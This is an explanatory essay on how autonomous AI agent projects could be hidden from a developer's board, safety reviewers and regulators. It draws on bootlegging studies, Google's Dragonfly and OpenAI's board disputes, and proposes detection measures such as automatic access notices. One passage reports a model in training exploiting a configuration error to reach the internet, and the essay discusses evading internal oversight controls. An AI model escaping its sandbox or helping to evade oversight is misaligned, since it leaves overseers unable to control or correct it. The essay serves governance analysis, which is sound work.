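# Covert AI agent projects inside a company: how they could be hidden from its board, safety staff and regulators, and what would expose them

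## What counts as a hidden agent project, and who is supposed to know

In a hidden agent project, people inside a company build or run an autonomous AI agent and hide the work from a body entitled to know about it, such as the company's board, its safety reviewers or a regulator. This is mainly a concern at the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because they make promises about what they build and few outsiders have the access to check them.

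In an invented example, a developer's chief executive tells the board that the company's new model only answers questions. Meanwhile, six engineers run the same model in a loop. A small program carries out each of the model's outputs as a command on the company's computers and feeds the result back as the next input. The engineers have given the model a login to the code repository, a cloud account with $50,000 a month to spend, and one instruction, to make the next training run cheaper. It runs all night, and nobody approves the individual steps. If the directors asked for a demonstration, they could type in questions and get answers, as the chief executive had described.

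### One model, two kinds of system

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, describes how engineers add "tool calling", in which some of the model's output encodes a call to a function, such as a file operation or an operating system command. The surrounding program intercepts the call, runs the function, appends the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a user asks for a bank transfer that he has described in an email. At each step the model either emits the next call (read the email, make the payment) or ends the task.

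In a promise to a board, a "tool" is an AI system that answers or assists but leaves the acting to a person. (Engineers also use the word for the functions that a model calls.) An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and carrying them out with such functions, without a person approving each step. A tool-only commitment is a developer's promise, or legal duty, to build only AI systems that answer or assist, and none that act autonomously.

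A system that only answers questions and an agent that acts can run on the same trained model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent as a combination of the model's parameters and a scaffold, which covers how the model is instructed and what it connects to. Behaviour depends on both, so adding a loop, stored memory and a set of credentials to the scaffold can turn a system that answers questions into one that spends money, with no change to the parameters. An inspector who examined only the parameters could not tell which of the two the company was running. OpenAI's own risk assessments are conditional in the same way. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company judged that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance "with the right tools and access".

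The scaffold can also be small. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes mini-swe-agent, which can read, search, edit and execute code with a command line as its only tool. Another agent, Codex CLI, has more than twenty tools, including one that lets the model request wider permissions during a session, so a reviewer's record of its permissions might be out of date before the session ends.

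*Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes three minimum requirements: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour over several steps, and a record of the state of things that persists between interactions. A basic chatbot does not meet the first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 publicly available agents, sets stricter requirements, including at least three autonomous tool calls, write access to a computer and the versatility to take on new tasks. The engineers' system might fail the versatility test because it does only one job, but it would still be the kind of system the directors believed the company did not have.

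For a tool-only commitment, it is more useful to ask whether the system can change anything outside the conversation, and whether a person approves each change, than to ask whether it is an agent. If a company promises "no agents" without settling those two points, some staff may break the promise in good faith, and others may break it knowingly and claim good faith afterwards.

### Internal deployment

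Nothing in the example reaches a customer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be working and performing tasks, which separates deployment from development.

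In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "only" in the usual definition, which would miss a model that does sensitive work inside the company but is also sold outside it. They instead count any model that does AI research, evaluates other models or maintains core infrastructure. Their objection is a good one when the definition counts models, but it has less force when the definition counts systems, which Stix and colleagues use to mean a model together with its prompts and databases. In the example, millions of people could be paying for the question-answering model while the loop around it existed only on one team's machines.

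Apollo Research's summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) names three features of internal deployment: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application. Kwon and Casper report that safeguards are often lower because developers use "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can also have powers no customer gets, such as starting a training run. Privileged access concerns who may use the system, which could be the whole staff, one team or the chief executive alone. It may include access to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who could rewrite the prompt might tell the system to act in that employee's own interest. Privileged application is what people use the system for, which ranges from help with their own work to having it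 run a whole project as a "virtual worker" that makes the decisions.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of this was conjecture, because they had no public evidence of what internal systems could reach. OpenAI has since supplied some. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stage between research and release in which employees use models for practical work. A Chinese news report on that post, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds that staff can give these models access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Agents working inside a developer are therefore ordinary by late 2026, and a hidden one would be an agent that is missing from the company's list of agents or falsely described on it.

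### Who is normally told, and by whom

A governance body is any person or group with the right to be told about a project and the power to object to it. OpenAI's published documents show how one developer sets up these bodies.

- Safety reviewers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads reports on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it revised its rules.
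- Senior management. Executives hear that advice and can approve or reject it under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks.
- The board and its committees. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions, and OpenAI (2025) has said that the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. A separate board, that of OpenAI Ireland, oversees the same class of risks for EU purposes, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.
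- Regulators. The company itself sends them incident reports and, under laws in California and New York, confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review risky releases before launch. More recently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026 and will let them see model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires. The assessors can publish their findings, subject to redactions of confidential material, but this gives them less power than a committee that can delay a release.

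Apart from those assessors, everyone on the list depends on what the company's own staff write. The reviewers read reports from technical staff, management reads the reviewers' reports, and the board and regulators hear from management. A false sentence in a technical report can therefore reach a regulator even if nobody above its author has lied.

The right to be told also has limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI says in its November post that its safety determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. A company could probably run an internal agent of modest ability for months before anyone had to tell the directors. Not disclosing a project becomes hiding it once a rule, a promise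 or a direct question covers the project, as the chief executive's own statement to the board did in the example.

### Secrecy of other kinds

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many things secret. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues for much more openness but grants that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. But trade secrets are meant to be kept from competitors and the public, and Charnock and colleagues show how developers could protect theirs while still informing a regulator. They could publish high-level summaries and put the sensitive details in non-public reports sent through secure channels. Commercial sensitivity can therefore explain why a project was missing from a press release, but not why the board had never heard of it.

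An authorised secret team is harder to classify. A company may confine a project to a dozen people, and Stix and colleagues think such limits can reduce the risk of misuse even as they weaken accountability. Whether the project counts as hidden depends on who authorised the secrecy. A chief executive can authorise keeping it from most of the staff, but not from the directors who supervise him, and he cannot excuse the company from a report that the law requires.

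An AI system can also act without any human's knowledge. METR calls this a rogue deployment when agents run autonomously in that way. According to IT之家, on 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. No employee was concealing anything. If engineers had noticed the connection, found it useful and kept quiet, the incident would have become a hidden project at that point, but one that some people knew about and could reveal.

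### Cases A, B and C

Case A is the unsanctioned team, in which a small group runs the agent without senior management's knowledge. The group deceives its managers and, through them, everybody else. Executives who assure the board that no such system exists are wrong but sincere. The opening example is a Case A if the chief executive believed what he said. According to Stix and colleagues, something like this could begin in a mundane way, because some companies appear to let staff make their own variants of a base model, and the variants are hard to track.

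If the chief executive had ordered the loop himself, the same code on the same machines would be a Case B, or executive project. In a Case B, senior executives deceive the board and the safety staff. The engineers may not be deceiving anyone, since they may well assume that the directors know. Stix and colleagues list "CEO and C-suite, without access by the board" among the groups that might have sole access to an internal system, though only as a possibility. Executives also run many of the controls meant to catch such a project, and can bypass or falsify them, which auditors call management override.

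In Case C, misreported purpose, the project has a name, a manager and a line in the budget, but its description is false. The records might list the agent as a coding assistant, or state that a person approves every action when no person does. Whoever writes the description deceives the people who rely on it, who may be the safety reviewers, the board, a regulator or all of them. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models where no outsider can check, but they think the incentives to mislead are weak because published frameworks and reports leave a written record that regulators can later use against the company. That seems right for a company weighing its long-term interests. It is less convincing for a project leader with a deadline, who gets the approval now and may have changed jobs before anyone checks the description again.

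Case C is also the easiest to confuse with an honest mistake, because people use the word "agent" loosely. Telling the two apart requires finding out what the author of the description knew. One case can also turn into another. If an executive discovers an unsanctioned team and decides not to tell the board, Case A becomes Case B.

### Motives, and the lack of a confirmed case

The most obvious motive is speed. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work. People who expect reviewers to refuse also have a reason not to ask, and Charnock and colleagues note that admitting to high autonomy with little human oversight could attract a regulator's attention. Competition is another motive. Stix and colleagues argue that a company that automated its AI researchers' work could pull far ahead of its rivals,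 and that keeping those rivals ignorant would itself be an advantage. Fear of leaks is also a motive, and it grows with every person who is told. Only the expected refusal is a reason to hide a project from reviewers in particular. The other motives are mostly reasons to hide it from competitors, and they extend to directors and regulators when the people in charge don't trust them to be discreet.

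No confirmed case of a hidden agent project at an AI developer is publicly known. How much comfort to take from that depends on how likely such a project would be to come out. Suppose somebody starts with a one-in-ten suspicion that one exists. If such projects had a 90% chance of exposure by now, the silence should bring the suspicion down to about 1%. If the chance were 20%, it should fall only to about 8%, which is hardly a change. (With a prior suspicion p and a chance of exposure d, the suspicion that remains is p(1−d)/(1−pd).)

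Nobody has measured d for AI developers, but there are reasons to think it is low for a small project. Kwon and Casper observe that a product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and outside research, while a system used only internally generates none of these, so regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist. Public catalogues do not help either, because Staufer and colleagues exclude company-internal products from their index. The absence of reports is better evidence against a large project that has run for years, because many people would have had to keep quiet about it. For small, recent projects, the nearest evidence comes from other corporate secrets that came out, where investigators, reporters and courts have established who hid what from whom.

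## Projects kept from a company's own reviewers: secret teams and Google's Dragonfly

The Skunk Works, at the aircraft maker Lockheed, is the best-known secret engineering team in business. Kelly Johnson founded it in 1943, and it built America's first jet fighter and later the U-2 spy plane. Augsdörfer (2004), in *Path dependency in unplanned R&D*, describes it as a kind of elite department that worked apart from the rest of the company, but officially and with management's approval. It does not count as a hidden project because management approved it.

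Augsdörfer complains that writers often use "skunk work", which has managers' approval, to mean bootlegging. Bootlegging is research that staff organise in secret, without their managers' authorisation, for the company's benefit. An unsanctioned team running an agent (Case A) would be bootlegging. Researchers have measured how common the practice is in ordinary laboratories.

### Research that staff hide from their managers

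In autumn 1982 Dr Cook, a senior researcher at the drug company Beecham, asked his manager to look into a new membrane filter that might help extract a compound from fermentation broth. The manager said no, but Cook and his team worked on it covertly with the filter's supplier for twelve months. Beecham eventually invested tens of millions of pounds in a plant that used the technology.

Augsdörfer looked for such cases at 57 companies in England, France and Germany. He carried out 123 interviews and tried to question both the head of research and a bootlegger at each company. He found that, on average, 5 to 10% of the researchers in a laboratory bootlegged, and that they spent roughly 5 to 10% of their working hours on it. He put the total at less than 1% of a laboratory's labour, and suspected that even this was too high because people liked to show off. He chose the companies arbitrarily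 and warned that his tables had no true statistical value.

Most of the hidden work was modest. At one engineering company, 40% of it went into checking that an idea was feasible before anyone proposed it, and 34% into improving existing products and processes. Troubleshooting, often to cover up a colleague's mistake, made up 20%, and only 5% went into new products. Of 31 companies that described what happened after a bootleg project was revealed, 26 had accepted the result. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and Augsdörfer noted that they had reasons to choose successes.

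In *Going Underground*, Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) found much more bootlegging at one large technology company, which they called Neptune. They sent an anonymous survey to all 600 of its senior scientists and engineers in 2010, received 408 replies and analysed the 238 that were complete. On average, these respondents reported spending 14% of their time on unofficial projects. Neptune gave them no free time for such work and required them to declare how they spent their hours, and their managers audited the declarations.

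The two estimates differ more than tenfold, probably in large part because the studies counted different things. Criscuolo and colleagues asked senior staff about any side project outside their formal work plans, using mild words such as "unofficial" to avoid frightening them, whereas Augsdörfer looked for people who ran covert projects. Neptune's figure is more useful for judging time sheets as a control, because the staff who wanted to hide a few hours a week filled in the sheets themselves.

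In the statistical model of Criscuolo and colleagues, a researcher who spent 23% of the week on bootlegging instead of 14% also had a 17% higher probability of getting the company's top rating for innovation, but people whose colleagues rarely bootlegged gained nothing. During the study, Neptune introduced a stricter procedure for selecting early ideas. Average bootlegging time fell, and people who increased theirs anyway became less likely to get the top rating. The study had no comparison company, so it cannot show that the new procedure caused either change. Other research is of little help, as *Bootlegging in high technology R&D departments* (Masoudnia, 2012) counted only a handful of studies, most of them based on one or a few cases.

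The people at Neptune were not trying to harm the company. One senior product developer avoided telling management about a new idea until it seemed worth the trouble, because otherwise "all you get is pain". Engineers at an AI developer could reason the same way and show their managers a working agent instead of asking permission to build one. Assessing a filter late does the company little harm, but reviewers are supposed to decide whether an agent that holds passwords and a budget should run at all, and they cannot do that after it has been running for months.

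Bootleggers in the older studies also had to keep their projects small, using spare hours and whatever equipment the laboratory already had. At an AI developer, that equipment includes the model, and the agent keeps working after the engineers have gone home, so a few spare hours would produce much more. The computing would be harder to pass off as spare. Neither study measures how many engineers would knowingly break a safety promise, since Criscuolo and colleagues define bootlegging to exclude anything that violates society's norms. The studies do establish that unsanctioned work is ordinary in research departments, and that colleagues and sometimes line managers know about it while senior managers do not.

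### Dragonfly and its privacy review

When executives run the hidden project (Case B), they also decide who attends meetings and who keeps a job. The closest well-documented example is Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. It involved no AI agent and fits Case B only in part. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Ryan Gallagher's reporting for The Intercept, which relied mainly on unnamed employees.

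A few executives, including Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, began discussing the search engine in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype in early 2017. They designed a phone app that would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest", and link each person's searches to a phone number. According to *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018), about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees had worked on it. Pichai appears to have left Scott Beaumont, Google's head in China, to run the project.

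Google's reviewers knew that Dragonfly existed. The company's legal, privacy and security teams review every new product before launch, and in January 2017 Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at Google, took on the privacy review. In The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, published in November 2018, he and three people who still worked there said that Beaumont and other executives had shut members of the privacy and security teams out of key meetings. Zunger, the only one of the four to give his name, said that Beaumont wanted the review to be a formality. At one meeting, the teams said they would check whether the system was secure against hackers, including state-backed ones, and whether users would control their own data. According to Zunger, Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

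The six to eight reviewers carried on and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that China's government would expect Google to serve its policing and surveillance system, and that the company would have little or no legal way to refuse. Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders. Google postponed the meeting several times, then held it in late June 2017 without notifying Zunger or the security team, so they missed it. Zunger thought this was deliberate. He was already leaving for another company and does not know what happened to the report.

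Two sources told The Intercept that leaders often discussed Dragonfly only in speech and took no notes at high-level meetings, to leave less of a paper trail. Zunger said that Beaumont's team stood between the other teams and discouraged them from talking to one another, even about technical problems. An engineer worried about one part of the system would therefore have had trouble finding out whether anyone working on another part shared the concern. Three sources said managers told some staff they would lose their jobs if they broke the confidentiality rules.

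The teams also had instructions not to raise Dragonfly directly with Pichai, the company's legal chief or its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Brin, a director, had argued for leaving China in 2010 because of censorship. Staff said Beaumont had assured them that Brin now wanted to return, but two sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views. Brin told employees in August 2018 that he had known nothing about the project until the press exposed it. Gallagher could not establish how much the other directors, apart from Pichai, knew about Dragonfly, though some had heard about Google's other work in China. If Zunger and his colleagues are right, executives obstructed the reviewers, but nobody has shown that they deceived the board.

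Google disputes the claim about the reviewers. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and the company declined to answer its questions. After the article appeared, Caesar Sengupta, an executive who helped lead Dragonfly, wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". A Google director of security and privacy said much the same, and the company called its privacy reviews "non-negotiable". Sengupta was defending his own project, while Zunger says he would probably have resigned over it if another job had not come up. The two sides may partly be describing the same events, since Google could have held a review and then ignored it, though that would not easily explain the June meeting.

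### The 265.com data

Dragonfly stayed secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept exposed it in August 2018. The outlet also reported that month that employees had circulated a letter demanding an ethics review that included ordinary staff, and had complained that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work.

In mid-August The Intercept revealed that Dragonfly's engineers had been using search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory owned by Google. The privacy team had not known this either. The directory's search box sent people on to Baidu, China's most popular search engine. The engineers had obtained large sets of the queries, and at least one had acquired a key that gave access to the data, according to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation*. They looked up which websites Google would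 show for the same queries, used a tool called BeaconTower to find out which of those sites China's internet filter blocked, and compiled a list of thousands for Dragonfly to leave out.

Google's privacy staff should normally have reviewed any such analysis of people's searches, but they learned of this one from the press and confronted the executives in charge. After a series of discussions, Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers switched to Chinese-language queries from people in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these differed so much from searches made in China that the team could hardly improve the accuracy of its results. Google moved several groups of engineers to other work. Two sources said the dispute had effectively ended the project.

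That may give the complaint too much credit. By the autumn, Google also faced staff protests, criticism from senators of both parties and a demand from the US vice-president to end the project. Two of The Intercept's own sources attributed the shelving to the leaks and the backlash. The pressure also gave executives more reason to give way to the privacy team than they had in 2017. But one source called the data "integral to Dragonfly", so losing it would have slowed the engineers regardless of the politics. The privacy team cut off the project's access to the data within months of finding out about it, even though nobody inside Google had told the team it existed.

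### Had the work stopped?

In July 2018, Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, asked engineers to have Dragonfly ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". In October, Pichai called it an experiment. Both descriptions could be true of a product waiting for a foreign government's approval, but staff on the project told The Intercept that Pichai's description had confused them. In December, Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans "right now" to launch the search engine, but some employees wanted a stronger assurance.

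The Intercept reported in March 2019 that a group of employees who did not work on Dragonfly had investigated it themselves. They monitored the code for Maotai and Longfei, the two phone apps that Google had planned to release in China. They also checked how many people remained in the project's cost centre, the budget heading a team is paid from. Each of their findings could have an innocent explanation.

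| What the employees found | If work was continuing | If work was winding down |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 code changes in December 2018 | A busy month, at the top of the usual range of 150 to 500 | Engineers were finishing their tasks before they moved |
| More than 400 changes in January and February 2019 | Development went on after Google had shelved the plan | If the figure covers both months together, the monthly rate had fallen by more than half |
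| About 100 people still in the cost centre | Google was keeping a budget for the project | The accounts had not caught up with the transfers |

Google did not respond to a request for comment on these findings. A confidential message that Sengupta sent to the Dragonfly staff in mid-December supports the innocent explanation. He told them there were no current plans to launch, and that the company had begun moving them to cost centres that reflected "what people are actually working on". Sources who knew the project said managers had told staff to finish their current work before starting anything new, and one of these sources still believed Dragonfly was dead. Colin McMillen, an engineer who resigned in February, expected executives to try again in a year or two under a different code name.

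The numbers could have come from either a project that was winding down or a smaller one that was still going. To tell which, somebody would have had to read the changes. New features would have been evidence against the company's account, while deletions, notes for storage or a count that fell to zero by the summer would have supported it. In July 2019 a Google vice-president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. His statement fits a project that was winding down, but it again came from the company itself.

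The employees could make this check only because people outside the project could see its code and cost centre. An AI developer can restrict access to both. Colleagues may also fail to recognise an agent. In January 2026, xAI engineer Sulaiman Ghori said on a podcast that the company was testing AI "human emulators" in office jobs, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human*. He said that they appeared on its organisation charts and that staff sometimes dealt with them without realising they were not human. This is one man's account, he left the company days later, and nothing in it suggests that xAI hid the test from its managers or reviewers. If it is accurate, it weakens any plan that relies on co-workers to notice an agent by its behaviour.

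### Notice and the power to stop

Google reviews products before they launch. Dragonfly would eventually have had to pass such a review, but an agent that only works inside the company never launches, so something else must prompt its review. Granting it access would be a good prompt. If the privacy team had received an automatic notice when the engineer got a key to the 265.com data, it would have learned about it then instead of from the press. A developer could similarly notify its safety reviewers whenever anyone gives a model a login, permission to change code or a computing budget.

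Such a notice should come from whoever runs those systems, and the project's leaders should not be able to block it. Zunger's team relied on the people it was reviewing to invite it to meetings, and it missed the most important one. An automatic notice would work best against an unsanctioned team, which has to get its access from somebody else. Executives could order the notices switched off, but the engineers who maintain them would then have to keep quiet. A notice would also contain only the purpose the applicant entered, so a project with a false description (Case C) would get past a reviewer who did not ask to see the system running.

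Reviewers who do find something need the power to stop it. In 2017 Zunger's team could only write a report and hope that senior leaders would read it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also only advise, and if executives were running the covert project, it would be advising the people hiding the agent. A stronger arrangement would let reviewers suspend an agent's logins and computing on their own authority, and executives who objected would have to appeal to the board. Mistaken suspensions would set the company's work back by some days, and the reviewers would have to justify them.

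Giving reviewers the power to halt projects could also backfire without the automatic notices. One Google employee said the biggest fear of Dragonfly's leaders was that "internal opposition would slow our operations", and leaders have more reason to hide a project from reviewers who can halt it. At Neptune, some researchers responded to stricter selection by doing more of their work in secret. A developer that plans to give its reviewers a veto should have the automatic notices working first.

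## How a board is left uninformed: OpenAI from 2022 to the 2026 trial

Unlike Google's privacy reviewers, who knew about Dragonfly but had no power to stop it, OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Five days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

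They sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the company behind ChatGPT, and their job was to hold that company to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. After three resignations earlier in 2023, the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

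Much of the evidence about what these directors knew comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI. Musk claimed that Altman and others had abandoned the charity's purpose. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, and heard Altman testify in person. Testimony under oath is better evidence than anonymous briefings, but Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute they were describing. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* also reported that Musk's lawyers were using such testimony to attack Altman's credibility.

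### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She repeated this under oath two years later. She said she had found out from screenshots and had not been surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She cited the launch as an example of a broader pattern of secrecy, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal.

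Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But she and Toner agree that nobody told the directors.

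The case for Altman is that ChatGPT did not look important before its release. People at OpenAI thought of it as a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. On this view, the company had only added a chat window to a model that was already available, and few boards would expect a briefing about that.

How much the silence counts against Altman depends on what else he told the directors. Leaving this decision out looks deliberate if they usually heard about small product decisions, but ordinary if they met rarely and talked mostly about money. Toner's lack of surprise suggests the second. That reflects badly on how OpenAI kept its board informed in general, but it makes this omission weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive. The directors also found out almost at once, because the product was public.

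### Three approvals from the Deployment Safety Board

In the winter of 2022, as OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint panel with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one. The allegation appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book excerpt by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts.

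Of the disputed items, this one bears most directly on safety oversight, because the directors relied on the DSB to do work they could not do themselves. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that they therefore could not tell how well those processes worked.

If Hagey's account is right, Altman's statement was false, but that does not prove he knew it was. He might have been told that all three enhancements had gone to the panel and assumed that all three had passed. To rule that out, an investigator would need to find out what Altman had read or heard before the meeting. Whether he knew matters for judging him, but it made little difference to the directors, who in either case would have believed that two enhancements had been approved when they had not.

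Even a real DSB approval may have been weak evidence of safety at the time. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test an AI model for safety, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the risks of advanced AI at OpenAI until 2024, described the incident in court. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

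Microsoft ran the test, so Altman was not solely responsible for the breach of procedure, and it may not have been his idea. The narrower complaint against him, according to Hagey, is that he failed to tell the board that the test had gone ahead without the DSB's approval. A director learned of it from an employee's remark.

Luck mattered more here than it had with the three enhancements. Altman had made a claim about those, so Toner could ask for the papers behind it. With no such claim about India, a director who had never heard of the test could not request its records. If the employee had assumed that the board already knew, the subject might not have come up.

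### Who owned the Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund was a $175 million investment fund. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it, which meant that OpenAI's investors would get none of its profits. Toner added that Altman had never told the board he owned the fund, while "constantly" presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

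Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund. That may well be true, since a fund's legal owner need not be the person who receives its profits. But a board can't decide whether an arrangement like this creates a conflict of interest unless it knows about it, and Altman's answer doesn't explain why he had not mentioned it. Related questions came up at the trial about OpenAI's dealings with companies he held a stake in, including the fusion energy company Helion. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, and he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

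The fund was unrelated to model safety. Its ownership was the easiest of these matters to check, because a fund's legal papers name its owner. The directors evidently had not seen those papers, or had not looked in them for the owner's name.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

Murati, an OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, The New Yorker has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati said she checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, found that his account did not match Altman's, and then made sure the model went through the DSB.

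Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different account, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

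Both versions include a false statement by Altman, but they differ on whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's is better supported, because she was testifying under oath about something she said she had done herself, while Molo was only asking Schizer to assume facts that Molo hoped to prove. Her version is also more favourable to OpenAI, which she had criticised in the same testimony, though it reflects well on her too. The DSB's records of the model would settle the matter, but they are not public. For now, it seems the DSB probably did review the model, and did so because Murati had asked Kwon a question.

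McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal department's position, but she may have been repeating what Murati had told the board.

### The letter about Q*

In the week of the dismissal, Anna Tong, Jeffrey Dastin and Krystal Hu of Reuters published a more dramatic explanation. Unnamed sources told them that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board shortly before it acted, warning of a powerful discovery that could be dangerous. The sources linked the warning to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve primary school mathematics problems. US lawmakers Warren and Trahan later cited the article in a letter to Altman.

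Reuters had not seen the researchers' letter, and a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received one. Hetzner reported that Toner has since denied that a technical advance frightened the directors. She had no obvious reason to hide such a letter, because it would have made the dismissal easier to defend. The claim remains unconfirmed and is weak evidence for any theory about what OpenAI was building in secret.

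### How the directors put it together

Senior people at OpenAI had doubts about Altman long before the directors acted. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), Murati wrote down her complaints about his management in September 2022 and apparently gave them to Altman himself. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal.

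Toner said the process began when Sutskever confided in her, Fortune (2026) reported. The three outside directors talked with him, and one or all of them asked him to collect supporting screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Murati supplied many of these. Sutskever put the screenshots into a 52-page memo, which gave the directors written evidence that had not come through Altman. Its first page accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying".

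Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. In 2024 she had said that he could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any one incident, and that the four directors who voted to dismiss him stopped believing him only after years of incidents.

It is reasonable to draw conclusions from a pattern like this, because several unlikely excuses are less believable together than any one alone. But Sutskever and Murati were collecting material to support a suspicion they already held, and nobody was counting the times Altman had told the board something accurate and complete. A dossier like theirs can show that a chief executive was sometimes wrong or silent, but it can't show how often. An honest executive who talks a great deal will also make some false statements over several years.

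Altman disputed the general charge in court. Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. He also described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had sometimes deceived her. But she described her criticism as "completely management related", wanted him to stay as chief executive, and thought the board had dismissed him through a process nobody could trust.

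### The review of 2024 and the verdict of 2026

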